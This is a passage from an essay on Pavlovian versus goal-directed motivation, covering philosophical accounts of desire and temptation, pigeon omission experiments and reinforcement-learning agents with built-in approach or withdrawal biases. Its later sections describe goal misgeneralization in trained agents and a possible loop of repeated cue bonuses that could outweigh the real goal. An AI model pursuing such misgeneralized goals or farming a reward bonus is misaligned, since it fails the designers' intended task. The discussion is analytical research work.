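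Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, gives states of this kind a different name, alief. An alief is a perception, a feeling and a movement linked by association. Visitors who step onto a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon must believe that it will hold them, but the sight of the drop makes some of them anxious and ready to retreat. People also hesitate to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, even though they know it is fudge. A belief moves someone to act only in combination with a desire, but according to Gendler's (2007) draft of the paper, an alief activates behaviour directly.

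Gendler thinks that other animals have aliefs too. The pigeon's alief might consist of seeing the lit key, expecting grain and pecking. This would explain how a pigeon can learn that pecking stops the grain from coming and still peck, much as a visitor can know that the walkway is safe and still hesitate.

A fixed cluster of this kind does not easily explain why salt-deficient rats approached a lever they had learned to avoid. If the lever had simply triggered disgust and retreat, they would have kept away. Perhaps the lever brought salt to mind, and the rats' bodily state then determined how they felt about the salt. But a mental state that changes with the animal's needs begins to look like a desire for salt.

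### Wanting the cue itself

Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, argue that incentive salience, the "wanting" that a reward cue triggers, is a real desire. Many addicts keep taking a drug they no longer enjoy and believe is ruining their lives. Holton and Berridge think the drug's effect on dopamine has given these addicts an intrinsic desire for it, so they want it for its own sake and not as a means to pleasure. Finding out that it brings no pleasure therefore doesn't remove the desire.

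They rely partly on a transfer experiment by Cindy Wyvell. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar and, in separate sessions, learned that a sound came before free sugar. Wyvell then infused amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, into some of the rats' brains. These rats showed no more signs of pleasure at the taste of sugar than the others did, and they pressed no more often in silence. But when the sound came on, they pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50% more than undrugged rats that heard it. The extra pressing stopped when the sound did. The rats had no obvious reason to expect better sugar only while the sound lasted.

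Holton and Berridge place such cravings between ordinary desires and intentions. A person weighs a desire to visit St Petersburg against other plans, whereas a craving leads to action unless the person resists it. People often can resist, at least for a time. Smokers wait until their flight has landed, and airline pilots who would lose their jobs over one failed drug test are very good at giving up drugs.

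Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, extend the account to everyday temptations such as chocolate, which they contrast with desires that depend on reasons. Someone who wants a new gadget may stop wanting it after reading bad reviews, without needing self-control. But a craving for chocolate can persist even when the person believes that eating more will be unpleasant.

This account implies that the pigeon desires the key itself. Holton and Berridge point out that pigeons make eating movements when they peck a key that signals food and drinking movements when they peck one that signals water. Many reflexes have an equally specific form, though, so this is weak evidence of desire. The sign-tracking rats that poked their noses into a hole to bring back a lever without food are better evidence. They had learned an arbitrary action to get the cue, as an animal that desires something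 should, according to the action theory. But wanting the cue to appear is not the same as wanting to touch it, and the pigeon loses its grain only by touching the key.

Pober's own theory identifies a desire with the brain's expectation of reward, which a cue can trigger. On this theory, the pigeon would also have a desire when it sees the light, but the desire would be for grain, because the light predicts grain.

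### Haas on weakness of will

The philosopher Julia Haas proposes replacing talk of desires with talk of reward and value. In *Weakness of Will*, Haas (2014) argues that people act against their better judgement because their Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed control systems are poorly coordinated. She describes the mechanism in a Brains Blog discussion, *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*. Each system estimates what the options are worth and how accurate that estimate is likely to be. The system with the highest expected accuracy then takes control, even if another system has found a better option. Haas assumes that judgement belongs to the goal-directed system, so a person acts against their judgement when another system takes control and favours a different option.

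Habit can make people act against their own judgment. The philosopher Donald Davidson described lying in bed, remembering that he had not brushed his teeth, and deciding that it would be better to stay in bed. He got up and brushed them anyway. Pavlovian control can have the same effect by interrupting a plan. In Haas's reading of an example from J. L. Austin, a tempting dessert stops the diner from considering any alternative to eating it. The diner can then take it calmly, without being overcome by a craving.

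Some pigeons kept pecking after hundreds of trials, which is a problem both for this account and for the theory that controllability sets the Pavlovian weight. By then, the instrumental estimate should be the more accurate one and should control behaviour.

Zina Ward objects in the same discussion that Haas's definition is too broad. Someone who sets out for a party and absent-mindedly drives to work has let habit take over, but has not shown weakness of will. Ward also asks whether such accounts leave anything irrational about weakness of will, as many philosophers think they should. Haas seems content if they leave nothing irrational, since *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* aims to explain the phenomenon without leaving a puzzle.

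### Is temptation a form of impatience?

George Ainslie explains temptation by the way people value delayed rewards. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward's present value is:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

The number k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose a bun is worth 5 to the dieter, the benefit of resisting it is worth 12 but comes four hours later, and k is 1 per hour. Five hours before passing the bakery, the dieter values the bun at 5/6, or about 0.8, and the benefit at 12/10, or 1.2. At the bakery, the bun is worth 5 and the benefit only 12/5, or 2.4. The dieter's preference has reversed, although neither reward has changed. If each hour of delay instead reduced value by the same proportion, the ratio between the two values would stay the same and the preference would never reverse.

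George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue instead divide the mind into two systems with different goals. As Dayan and colleagues describe the theory, the affective system pursues only short-term goals, while the deliberative system pursues both short-term and long-term ones and can override the affective system through willpower, which takes effort. If people ignore the effort that using willpower will take in the future, the theory also produces hyperbolic discounting. Dayan and colleagues object that the theory leaves out the division of instrumental control into habits and plans, since only plans are really deliberative.

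Neither theory easily explains the pigeon's behaviour, because the task offers no smaller, sooner reward. The affective system's short-term goals would favour holding back for six seconds and then eating.

Ainslie (2017), however, objects to the Pavlovian explanation, arguing that conditioning governs only what an animal expects. On this view, a cue can make someone expect a drink, but it cannot make them drink. In support, Ainslie notes that conditioned responses differ from the original responses, that people can bring some of them under voluntary control, and that motivated behaviour can override them. Ainslie concludes that even cravings must be rewarding in some way, and that all motives must compete on a common scale of reward.

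The omission experiments make this hard to accept as it stands. Pecking always cancelled the grain, so grain cannot have rewarded the pecks. Ainslie could answer that pecking is rewarding in itself. But the pigeons preferred keys that signalled grain, and the newly hatched chicks made different movements for food and water. The supposed reward would therefore have to depend on what the bird expects and come from the movement that matches it. That brings back a direct link between expectation and behaviour, which the objection was meant to rule out.

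An experimenter could test whether pecking is rewarding by letting pigeons choose between two chambers. In both, a key would light up before grain arrived, whatever the bird did, but in one a clear screen would cover the key. Birds that find pecking rewarding should prefer the chamber without the screen.

Ainslie is probably right that competing motives need a common scale. The 2006 model has one, since it adds the Pavlovian and instrumental terms before the bird chooses. But the Pavlovian term is the reward the bird expects from the situation, so the bird can end up pecking even when it expects no reward from the peck itself.

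Another proposal, from the psychologist Agnes Moors in the Brains Blog discussion, is that someone who smokes despite valuing health is usually pursuing a different goal, such as relief from stress. On this view, a pigeon that keeps pecking would also be pursuing some other outcome. Turning off the light was a plausible candidate, but Schwartz's birds kept pecking even when pecking no longer turned it off.

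### The dieter at the bakery

Dayan and colleagues imagine someone on the way to work who turns aside for a cream bun, or whose whole route bends towards the bakery. Suppose that this person is on a diet and that the baker makes one of three changes. The baker might take the buns out of the window but go on selling them inside. Or one bun might stay in the window while the baker sells the rest from a counter round the corner. Or the shop might be shut, with a bun still on display. The explanations do not cover these cases directly, but their general claims suggest the following predictions for a dieter who knows about the change:

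| Explanation | Buns out of sight | Buns sold round the corner | Shop shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach response (Dayan and colleagues) or alief (Gendler) | Weaker pull | Drawn to the window | Still drawn to the window |
| Cue-triggered desire (Holton and Berridge) | Weaker craving, unless the dieter thinks of buns | Drawn to the window, but may go on to the counter | Craves the bun anyway |
| Competing systems (Haas) | Lapse less likely | Window under Pavlovian control, counter if a plan leads there | Drawn to the window under Pavlovian control |
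| Hyperbolic discounting (Ainslie) | Little change | Goes to the counter if it is quick to reach | Walks on |
| Affective and deliberative systems (Loewenstein and O'Donoghue) | Weaker pull, if feelings depend on seeing food | Goes to the counter | Walks on, unless feelings ignore the locked door |

Moving the counter is the most useful change, because approaching a bun is then no longer the way to get one. Köhler's dog faced a similar choice when food lay just behind the fence. She stayed at the wire, although she had just gone round the fence to reach food further away, so impatience alone can hardly explain her behaviour. People know about glass and locked doors, so a Pavlovian response might only slow the dieter down at the window.

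Hiding the buns tests whether seeing food matters apart from how soon one could eat it. Neil Levy, another contributor to the Brains Blog discussion, thinks people often control themselves by avoiding such cues, and that shops put sweets by the checkout to make this difficult. If hidden buns tempt people less even though they are just as quick to buy, discounting cannot fully explain the temptation. Ainslie could add that seeing a bun creates an appetite, which makes eating it more rewarding.

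Levy also thinks a cue can change the dieter's mind, so that buying the bun briefly seems the right thing to do. Ainslie's theory involves a change of preference too. Haas allows the dieter to buy the bun while still thinking it a mistake, as do Holton and Berridge. Asking dieters at the counter what they think they should do would help distinguish these views, although people may not always know their own judgement.

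### Facts and words

Several of these disagreements are factual. Experiments can show whether temptation depends on seeing the food or on how soon one could have it, whether pecking is rewarding, and whether a cue triggers only fixed movements or also flexible pursuit of the reward. Cues seem to trigger both. In the omission experiments, animals kept responding despite the consequences, while Wyvell's rats worked harder at a learned action when they heard the cue. Drug users also work hard and inventively to get drugs, which a fixed approach response could not explain.

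Other disagreements concern the word "desire". Gendler could accept everything that Dayan and colleagues say about the peck and attribute it to an alief, while a philosopher who counts any motivating state as a desire could accept the same facts and attribute it to a desire to peck. Even Holton and Berridge differ on whether to put "wanting" in quotation marks. Berridge usually does, to distinguish it from the everyday notion, while Holton sees no need to.

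On the action theory, the pigeon's pecking does not come from a second desire that competes with its desire for grain, because the bird does not peck to achieve anything. But if the sight of the bun also makes the dieter look for the counter, find the money and buy one, the dieter desires the bun by almost any definition, because these actions depend on what they achieve.

Whether we call a motivation a desire can still affect how much we blame someone for acting on it. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder identify desires with what the brain treats as rewarding when it arrives. On their account, addiction inflates the reward the brain expects from a drug, which adds a motivating force that is not part of the addict's desire. Because they judge people by their desires, they hold addicts less responsible for what this extra force makes them do. Pober thinks the expectation is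 itself the desire. If so, the extra force is part of the addict's desire, and this argument for reducing the blame fails.

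## What happens when engineers build Pavlovian responses into agents?

Agents with built-in Pavlovian responses often learn faster or take less damage than agents without them, if the response suits the task and does not influence behaviour too strongly. Engineers have tested this mostly in simulated mazes. Artificial agents are easier to study than animals in one respect, because the designer knows which part of the agent is Pavlovian and can run the same agent again without it.

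### A prediction and a threshold

In the simplest design, an agent learns to predict an event, and a fixed rule produces a response whenever the prediction passes a threshold. Experience changes the timing of the response but not the response itself. Joseph Modayil and Richard Sutton described this method in 2014. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) explains that the best threshold depends on how far ahead the prediction looks, how accurate it is and how much time the response needs to take effect.

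Such a controller would do badly on the omission schedule. If it pecked whenever the state value v was above 0.5, the feedback loop from the pigeon model would leave it with about half the grain. It could not improve, because it learns nothing about what its pecks do.

Pilarski and colleagues tested a version of the method in a simulated winter clearing called Frost Hollow. An agent moves along a row of seven squares. It gains half a unit of heat for each step it spends in the sunbeam on the middle square, and six units earn a point. In the simplest condition, a cold wind blows for two steps after every eight calm ones, and an agent that is not sheltering on one of the two end squares loses all its heat. Shelter is three steps from the sunbeam, so an agent that waits for the wind before leaving gets there too late.

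A second learner predicts how many steps remain until the next gust. When it predicts three or fewer, it sends a warning, which is the fixed response in this design. The walking agent receives the warning as an additional observation, rather than being moved by it, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning what to do about it.

Agents without the warning earned nothing. Most of those with a learned warning earned points regularly, even when the time between gusts varied. In the steady wind, the warnings became reliable within about 500 steps. But the walking agent had no record of how long ago the last gust had ended, so without the warning it could not tell when to leave. The warning may have helped because it supplied this information rather than because a fixed rule produced it. An agent with its own clock would have been a useful comparison.

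When four units of heat were enough for a point, agents did worse with a warning than without one, even when the warning was always correct. Eight calm steps in the sunbeam yield exactly four units, so an agent can stay there even when the wind blows. Agents without a warning learned to do this. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore a signal takes longer than learning without it.

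They also tried the task in virtual reality, with a person as the walker. The only participant was a member of the research team, so this pilot is weak evidence of how other people would use such warnings.

### A separate memory for pain

In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Pranav Mahajan and colleagues build the fixed response into the choice itself, as the 2006 pigeon model does, but with punishment in place of reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards and punishments together, so a large enough reward can make up for any amount of pain. This is a problem for an animal or robot that might not survive the pain.

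Their model keeps the usual action values Q, which it learns from rewards and punishments combined. It also learns a punishment value, Vp, from punishments alone:

p = −min(R, 0)

new Vp = Vp + η(p + γ × Vp(next situation) − Vp)

R is the outcome of a step, and p is the size of any punishment in it. A painful step with R = −0.1 gives p = 0.1, and a reward of 1 gives p = 0, so a reward cannot cancel out earlier pain.

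On each square of a maze, certain actions count as withdrawal, and only these get a boost from Vp:

tendency to withdraw = (1 − ω)Q + ωVp

tendency to do anything else = (1 − ω)Q

The softmax rule then turns these tendencies into probabilities.

The boost can make an agent retreat when it should go forward. Suppose a painful square lies between the agent and a goal worth 1, and γ is 0.99, as in the simulations. Going forward is worth −0.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.89. Stepping back and returning later is worth about 0.87, because it delays the goal by two steps. Vp is about 0.1. If these are the only two options and μ is 26, roughly its value at the end of training, the agent steps back 39% of the time at ω = 0, 46% at ω = 0.1, 74% at ω = 0.5 and 91% at ω = 0.9. The agent has the right action values throughout, but at the higher weights it mostly steps back even though going forward is worth more.

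### Letting surprise set the weight

Mahajan and colleagues also wanted the weight to fall as the agent gets to know its surroundings. They use a running average of recent surprise, Ω, where surprise is the size of the instrumental prediction error, whether positive or negative. With the settings for their first maze, the rule is:

new Ω = Ω + 0.06 × (size of the error − Ω)

ω = 6.5 × Ω, up to a maximum of 1

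Because the rule ignores the sign of the error, better-than-expected outcomes also strengthen withdrawal. If every value starts at 0, a first painful step produces an error of size 0.1 and raises the weight ω to about 0.04, while reaching the goal for the first time produces an error of size 1 and raises ω to 0.39. In the mazes, ω also starts at 0 because the researchers had no principled way to choose another starting point. The agent therefore has no extra caution until something has surprised it, although an inborn response should be most useful before then.

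Surprise also differs from lack of control, which Dorfman and Gershman's theory uses to set the Pavlovian weight in people. A shock that came every time, whatever the agent did, would be uncontrollable, but it would soon stop being surprising and ω would fall towards 0. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish between kinds of uncertainty.

### Less pain, more steps

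In the first maze, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal with a reward of 1, and some squares on the way carry a penalty of 0.1. One step in ten goes sideways by chance. The researchers measured each agent's total pain and total steps, averaged over ten runs of 1,000 episodes each.

Agents with fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.5 incurred less pain than a purely instrumental agent, and 0.5 was safer than 0.1. But they also needed more steps to reach the goal, particularly at 0.5. At 0.9, the agent kept withdrawing and took so long to find the goal that it accumulated a lot of pain anyway.

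The agent with the flexible weight was almost as safe as the one with ω = 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight fell during training and settled at 0.42. It could not fall to zero because the random sideways steps kept producing prediction errors.

This advantage is hard to interpret because the researchers tuned the surprise rule for each maze but did not tune the three fixed weights. They claim only that good settings for the rule exist. A fairer comparison would use the best fixed weight for the same maze. A weight of 0.42 is close to 0.5, and it is unclear how much of the reduction in steps came from the weight changing over time.

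The withdrawal responses also benefited from earlier training in the same maze. To find them, the researchers first trained an agent there with punishments only, starting it from random squares. They treat the result as a product of evolution, but evolution could hardly give an animal the right escape from every spot in a particular maze. The researchers also don't seem to count the punishments from this earlier training in their comparison.

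A constant Pavlovian bias can reduce the reward an agent earns, as in a T-shaped maze where the left arm holds a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but the way to the right crosses a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. After discounting, the right arm is only slightly better, and a purely instrumental agent ends up in each arm about equally often. As the fixed weight on the bias rises, the agent goes right less often, so it has fewer chances to learn that this side leads to the larger reward. Mahajan and colleagues also see an advantage in this, since the agent gives up some reward in exchange for a rough limit on its losses.

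In a third maze, with three routes that differed in how painful they were, the agent became safer as the fixed weight rose to 0.7. Above that, it could suffer more pain as well as take more steps, because it stayed on the pain-free squares while searching for the reward, and the longer search led to more accidental steps onto painful squares.

None of this shows that safety requires a Pavlovian system. The researchers accept that a purely instrumental agent might behave similarly if punishments counted for more. In the T-maze, for example, doubling the penalty for pain would subtract at least 1 from the right arm's reward of 1, making the left arm the better choice. A comparison with such an agent would show whether the separate memory adds anything.

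### Jellyfish in virtual reality

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether people use a flexible weight by having 28 healthy adults respond to coloured jellyfish in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a person either touched the jellyfish or pulled their hand back. For controllable colours, the correct choice led to a painful electric shock 20% of the time and the wrong one 80%. Touching was correct for some colours, so an inborn tendency to withdraw should have caused mistakes with those colours.

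Two of the four colours were controllable throughout. The other two carried a 50% chance of a shock in the first half, whatever the person did, and became controllable in the second. The researchers expected the bias towards withdrawal to weaken as the uncertainty fell.

On average, people received 89 shocks. Guessing would have led to about 120, and choosing perfectly from the first trial would have led to about 66. However, direct measures of the bias in people's choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect.

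The evidence for a flexible weight comes from fitting models to the same data. A model in which surprise set the weight predicted choices better than one with a constant weight, and the same was true when the models also had to predict reaction times. Adding a constant preference for one action, which for most people was touching, improved the predictions more than either kind of Pavlovian weight did.

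The experiment is also an easy test of the flexible model, because uncertainty only decreased. People were getting used to the shocks and practising the movements at the same time, and a declining weight could fit any bias that fades with practice. Mahajan and colleagues point out that a stricter test would include colours that become less predictable in the second half. If surprise sets the weight, the bias should then grow again.

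### A search guided by radio cues

The avoidance model has only a response to punishment. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) give their agents both approach and avoidance responses. Four simulated agents search a 24-by-36 grid for a radio beacon and succeed once their combined measurements can locate it to within about half a metre.

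Two features of the building serve as cues. Gates, such as doorways, tend to lead to places with a clear line of sight to the beacon. In areas without GPS, agents lose track of their own position, which spoils their measurements. Each agent chooses between moves by a score:

score = Q + β × g

The term g equals |v|, the absolute value of the state value, for a move that enters a gate from a place without a clear view. It equals −|v| for a move into an area without GPS and 0 for all other moves. The weight β stays at 1.

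Q combines habit and planning. The agent learns one set of action values from real steps and another by replaying remembered steps. It relies more on the set whose predictions have been more accurate. A low battery or a long mission lowers the reward for each step, which discourages detours.

Shan and colleagues compared agents with and without the Pavlovian term, and with and without planning. In 40 runs of the simulation, agents with both settled soonest, after about 200 of 1,200 episodes. At the end of training, agents that could plan but had no Pavlovian term still touched the edge of the GPS-free area, while those with the term stayed well away from it. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) described an earlier simulation of the same kind, in which the Pavlovian term made agents learn much sooner even when they could not plan.

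However, Shan and colleagues assume that the agents have already learned what the cues mean. They also set the bonus for entering a gate and the penalty for entering a GPS-free area by hand, at 8 and −8. The gates in the simulation lead the right way, so the results show that correct hints speed up a search, but not what happens when a hint is wrong.

The equations suggest that a wrong hint could do lasting harm. A gate attracts the agent in proportion to the size of v, whether v is positive or negative. In the pigeon model, losing grain lowers v and so weakens the pecking. Here, if bad experiences drove v far below zero, the gate would attract the agent more strongly, and only the instrumental values could keep it away.

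The bonus might also compete with the search. Under the published equations, an agent gets 8 points every time it enters a gate from a place without a clear view, and 100 for locating the beacon. With the discount factor of 0.98, stepping in and out of a gate indefinitely would be worth about 200 points. The trained agents did not do this, so the actual program may limit the bonus. Still, a designer who rewards an agent for reaching a cue has to make sure that repeated visits to the cue are not worth more than reaching the goal.

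### Other ways to learn safely

*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) divides safe-learning methods into those that change the agent's goal and those that change how it explores. One method of the first kind, conditional value at risk, has the agent maximise the average of its worst outcomes. Suppose one route always earns 5, while another earns 10 nine times in ten and loses 20 one time in ten. The second route has the higher average, 7 against 5, but an agent that considers only the worst tenth of outcomes compares −20 with 5 and takes the first route.

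Another method sets a limit on expected harm and maximises reward within it. Both methods make the designer's idea of safety explicit, but they require more information. Conditional value at risk needs an estimate of how likely different outcomes are, and a limit on harm needs a way to measure harm and a decision about how much to accept.

A Pavlovian bias changes the actions an agent takes while learning, but not its goal, and this needs little computation. Other methods also give up speed for safety. Mahajan and Seymour cite work showing that stricter limits on harm slow reward learning. They also describe an earlier design, MaxPain, which learns from reward and punishment separately. When an extended version was tested on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, learning early to avoid pain helped the robot reach its goals later.

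The avoidance model does not quite belong among methods that only change exploration, because ω, the weight on its Pavlovian bias, was still 0.42 after 1,000 episodes. Its designers could remove the bias at that point by setting ω to 0, and the agent would then follow its action values, which do not include the Pavlovian boost. This would work well in parts of the maze that the agent had explored thoroughly. It might not help much in the T-maze, because an agent that has rarely gone right has had little chance to learn what is there.

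When to reduce such a bias therefore matters as much as how strong to make it. A withdrawal response can protect a learner that does not yet know where the dangers are, but it can later keep the learner from finding out that a place has become safe. Mahajan and Seymour list unlearning outdated avoidance as an open problem. Surprise is only a partial solution, because an agent that avoids a place gets no surprises there.

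In all these designs, the engineers chose the response and wrote the rule that triggers it. The experiments can show how such a response affects an agent, but they give no reason to expect it in an agent built without one.

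## Could training alone produce such responses in an artificial agent?

Training alone could in principle produce such responses, but no experiment has yet shown this. Engineers wrote the approach and withdrawal responses of the agents in the previous section by hand. An agent trained only on reward might also learn to approach signs of reward, because doing so usually leads to reward. But once approaching began to reduce the agent's reward, ordinary training would tend to remove the response, so something would have to protect it for it to persist.

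### What would count

A Pavlovian response in a trained agent should have the same features as the pigeon's pecking. It should become stronger when the agent predicts more reward, regardless of how the response affects that reward, and it should persist on an omission schedule even while the agent keeps learning.

Predicted reward is easier to measure in an artificial agent than in a pigeon, because many agents contain a critic, and an engineer can read its value estimates at every step.

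Other faults can make an agent act against its own reward. An outdated habit is a response that used to earn reward and that the agent has not yet unlearned. An agent with a fixed action preference, such as always moving right, makes the same movement whether it predicts a large reward or none.

Faulty generalisation is a third possibility. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. They then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent could not have told from its training whether the colour or the shape mattered. If the designers wanted lines, the agent would lose reward, but only because it had learned the wrong description of its target.

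### Why continued training should remove the response

The calculations in this part and the next two are the author's own, based on standard equations. They start with the pigeon's task, where withholding a peck earns a reward of 1. The learner now uses a policy-gradient method, which stores preferences between actions instead of action values and adjusts them to make rewarded actions more likely.

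Let x be the learned preference for withholding, and suppose that a Pavlovian term of strength B pulls the agent towards pecking:

p(withhold) = σ(x − Bv)

After each trial, the learner compares the reward with the state value v and adjusts x, with a learning rate α:

after withholding, x rises by α(1 − v)(1 − p)

after pecking, x rises by αvp

Withholding brings more reward than the agent expected and pecking brings less, so the learner makes withholding more likely after either action. Both updates raise x, by an average of αp(1 − p) per trial, which stays above zero as long as the agent sometimes withholds and sometimes pecks.

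Since v never exceeds the reward of 1, the Pavlovian pull never exceeds B, but x can grow without limit. Eventually x exceeds the pull, and the agent withholds on nearly every trial.

With B = 4, the pull is as strong as in the 2006 model with ω = 0.8 and μ = 5, where the bird withholds on only 38% of trials because action values are bounded. The policy-gradient learner has no such limit, so the pull delays learning but does not prevent it. If α = 0.2, x starts at 0 and v keeps pace with behaviour, the learner needs roughly 230 trials to reach 95% withholding, compared with about 120 without the Pavlovian pull.

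If training can change B as well, the response fades even sooner. The errors that raise x also lower B, because a weaker pull makes withholding more likely.

Ordinary value learning doesn't create such a pull, so Dayan and colleagues had to add it to their model by hand. An artificial agent that had one and chose by bounded action values, as the simulated pigeon does, would keep losing reward.

### How a response could survive

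The simplest way training could produce such responses is by stopping too early. Suppose an agent without any Pavlovian term has learned to favour approach by e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1. With α = 0.2, it needs about 130 trials on the omission schedule before it withholds half the time. If it favours approach by e¹⁰ to 1, it needs about 110,000, because it almost never withholds and so almost never learns that withholding is rewarded. In an experiment of ordinary length, such an agent could seem permanently unable to stop approaching, although its behaviour is just an outdated habit.

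Such a response could also arise because the actor, which chooses the actions, shares features with the critic. Suppose one internal feature both raises the predicted reward and makes pecking more likely. When grain arrives, the critic strengthens this feature, and the tendency to peck grows as a side effect. This side effect has the same form as the term Bv, so it would follow predicted reward even if no designer intended it. But the actor usually has its own weights too, and these can outgrow the side effect just as x outgrew B. The response would last only if the actor could not adjust its behaviour in this situation separately from others.

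An outer process, such as evolution, can also build the response into a learner that cannot remove it. *How to Shift Bias* discusses the Baldwin effect, an idea from 1896 about how learning and evolution interact. An animal that can learn a useful behaviour survives even if it inherits only part of it, which gives evolution time to supply the rest. Learning also takes time and energy and involves mistakes, so an instinct can be better. As *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) describes it, learning changes which genes spread without changing the genes themselves. Over generations, selection favours variants that produce something close to the learned behaviour from the start.

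Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated the Baldwin effect in a simple computer simulation, and David Ackley and Michael Littman extended the result to problems in which fitness varies continuously. This work makes it plausible that an artificial agent could inherit an approach response. The response would not necessarily be Pavlovian, because the Baldwin effect can just as well produce a fixed movement whose strength does not depend on predicted reward.

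What the agent inherits also affects whether a response lasts. Mahajan and Seymour describe a list by Christopher Watkins, who developed Q-learning, of the kinds of innate knowledge a learner could have. It includes initial policies and values and, separately, bounds on them. An inherited initial policy only sets the starting point of x, which the agent can change by learning, while an inherited bound on x could preserve a response for life.

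A short life could also preserve the pull. After 20 trials in the example with B = 4, the agent still pecks about 64% of the time, compared with 28% for an agent without the pull. If approach is rewarded in most situations an agent meets, and the agent meets each one only a few times, there is little selection against the pull.

Meta-learning could give a single network the kind of built-in biases that evolution produces over generations. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), researchers trained a recurrent network, which has a memory, on a series of related tasks, with its previous action and reward as part of its input. The network's internal activity came to carry out a second learning procedure, which could differ greatly from the one that trained its weights. This second procedure had biases that suited the training tasks. For instance, when the payoffs of different options depended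 on one another, the network exploited that dependence.

If approaching signs of reward had led to reward in nearly every training task, the inner procedure might include a tendency to approach whatever predicted reward. The network could then learn that a new cue predicted reward and approach it, but adapt poorly if approaching cancelled the reward. This is perhaps the most plausible way for training alone to produce a Pavlovian response, since the agent would still be learning while the response persisted. Including omission tasks in the outer training would remove the advantage of this tendency.

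### A penalty for leaving an earlier policy

Engineers often train a model further on reward while penalising it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. This is common with language models, where the penalty helps preserve abilities from earlier training. It can also preserve a bias, however long training continues.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, cite the standard result for the policy that such training favours. For a single choice, it can be written as:

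new probability of an action ∝ earlier probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the action's reward, and β is the penalty coefficient, which sets how costly it is to depart from the earlier policy. For the choice between withholding and pecking, this becomes:

p(withhold) = σ(earlier log odds of withholding + reward difference/β)

Suppose the earlier policy favours approach by e³ to 1, so its log odds of withholding are −3. The reward difference is 1, and β is 0.5. The expression inside σ is then −3 + 2 = −1, and the agent withholds with a probability of only about 0.27. More training would not raise this probability, because it is already the best compromise between reward and penalty. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.2 would raise it to about 0.88.

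This bias persists under an omission schedule with learning switched on, but it does not yet change with predicted reward. The earlier policy contributes −3 whatever reward the agent expects, so doubling the reward would strengthen only the reason to withhold, and the agent would withhold more often, on about 73% of trials. In the 2006 model with ω = 0.8, by contrast, doubling the reward makes the bird withhold slightly less.

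The two models coincide if the earlier policy's preference for approach depends on predicted reward. Suppose that preference is 3v instead of 3, and that the learner treats v as a given feature of the situation. With β = 0.5, the equation becomes:

p(withhold) = σ(2 − 3v)

This is the 2006 model with μ = 5 and ω = 0.6, in which the agent settles at about 57% withholding. So a penalty could preserve a true Pavlovian response indefinitely if earlier training had produced one.

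### Networks trained in mazes and games

No trained network is known to show all the features of a Pavlovian response, mainly because researchers have tested for other things. None of the experiments described below used an omission schedule.

One network that looks promising at first finds its way through mazes to a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the five-by-five-square area in the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, then studied what it did when the cheese was elsewhere. Sometimes it went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

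The researchers analysed more than 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The network was more likely to go for the cheese if it was fewer steps away. It also seemed more likely to do so if the cheese was closer in a straight line, even for the same number of steps. An agent that maximised discounted reward would generally consider only the number of steps, since it cannot walk through walls. The network's behaviour therefore resembles that of Köhler's dog at the fence.

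The effect of straight-line distance is uncertain, though. A statistical model with three measures of distance correctly predicted 82.4% of the network's choices, and 81.7% when straight-line distance to the cheese was left out. That distance was also closely correlated with the number of steps to the cheese, which makes their effects hard to separate. Across 13 networks trained with corner areas of different sizes, the estimated effect of straight-line distance was zero in three and reversed in one. Mini and colleagues suspect that straight-line distance matters, but are more confident that the number of steps does.

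They also found 11 channels in the network that track the cheese's position. Raising a single number in one channel often made the network head for the corresponding place in the maze. In another test, they recorded how the network's activity changed when cheese was present. Subtracting this difference made the network seek cheese less, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference had no effect. This suggests that the difference represents where the cheese is more than how attractive it is.

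None of this shows that the network's approach to the cheese depended on predicted reward. Reaching the cheese always earned the same 10 points. The researchers also kept the weights frozen, so they could not see whether the network would have stopped approaching cheese that disappeared when the network came near.

A game with keys and chests provides a closer example of an attraction that reduces reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent delayed its reward by going out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had collected.

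An outdated habit is a simpler explanation of the agent's behaviour than sign-tracking, because collecting keys had earned reward in training. The behaviour does look rather like sign-tracking, since keys had also come before reward. A Pavlovian account would predict that keys attract the agent more when the chests are worth more, but the experiment did not vary the chests' value.

In another game, CoinRun, the researchers could compare an agent's actions directly with its predictions of reward. The agent had learned to collect a coin that always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The agent's critic, which predicted reward, also produced high values for the end of the level, and its output hardly changed in response to the coin.

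Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, so an agent drawn to predicted reward should have stopped there or come back. Instead, all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept moving right. Its actions here did not follow predicted reward, and a learned preference for moving right explains them better.

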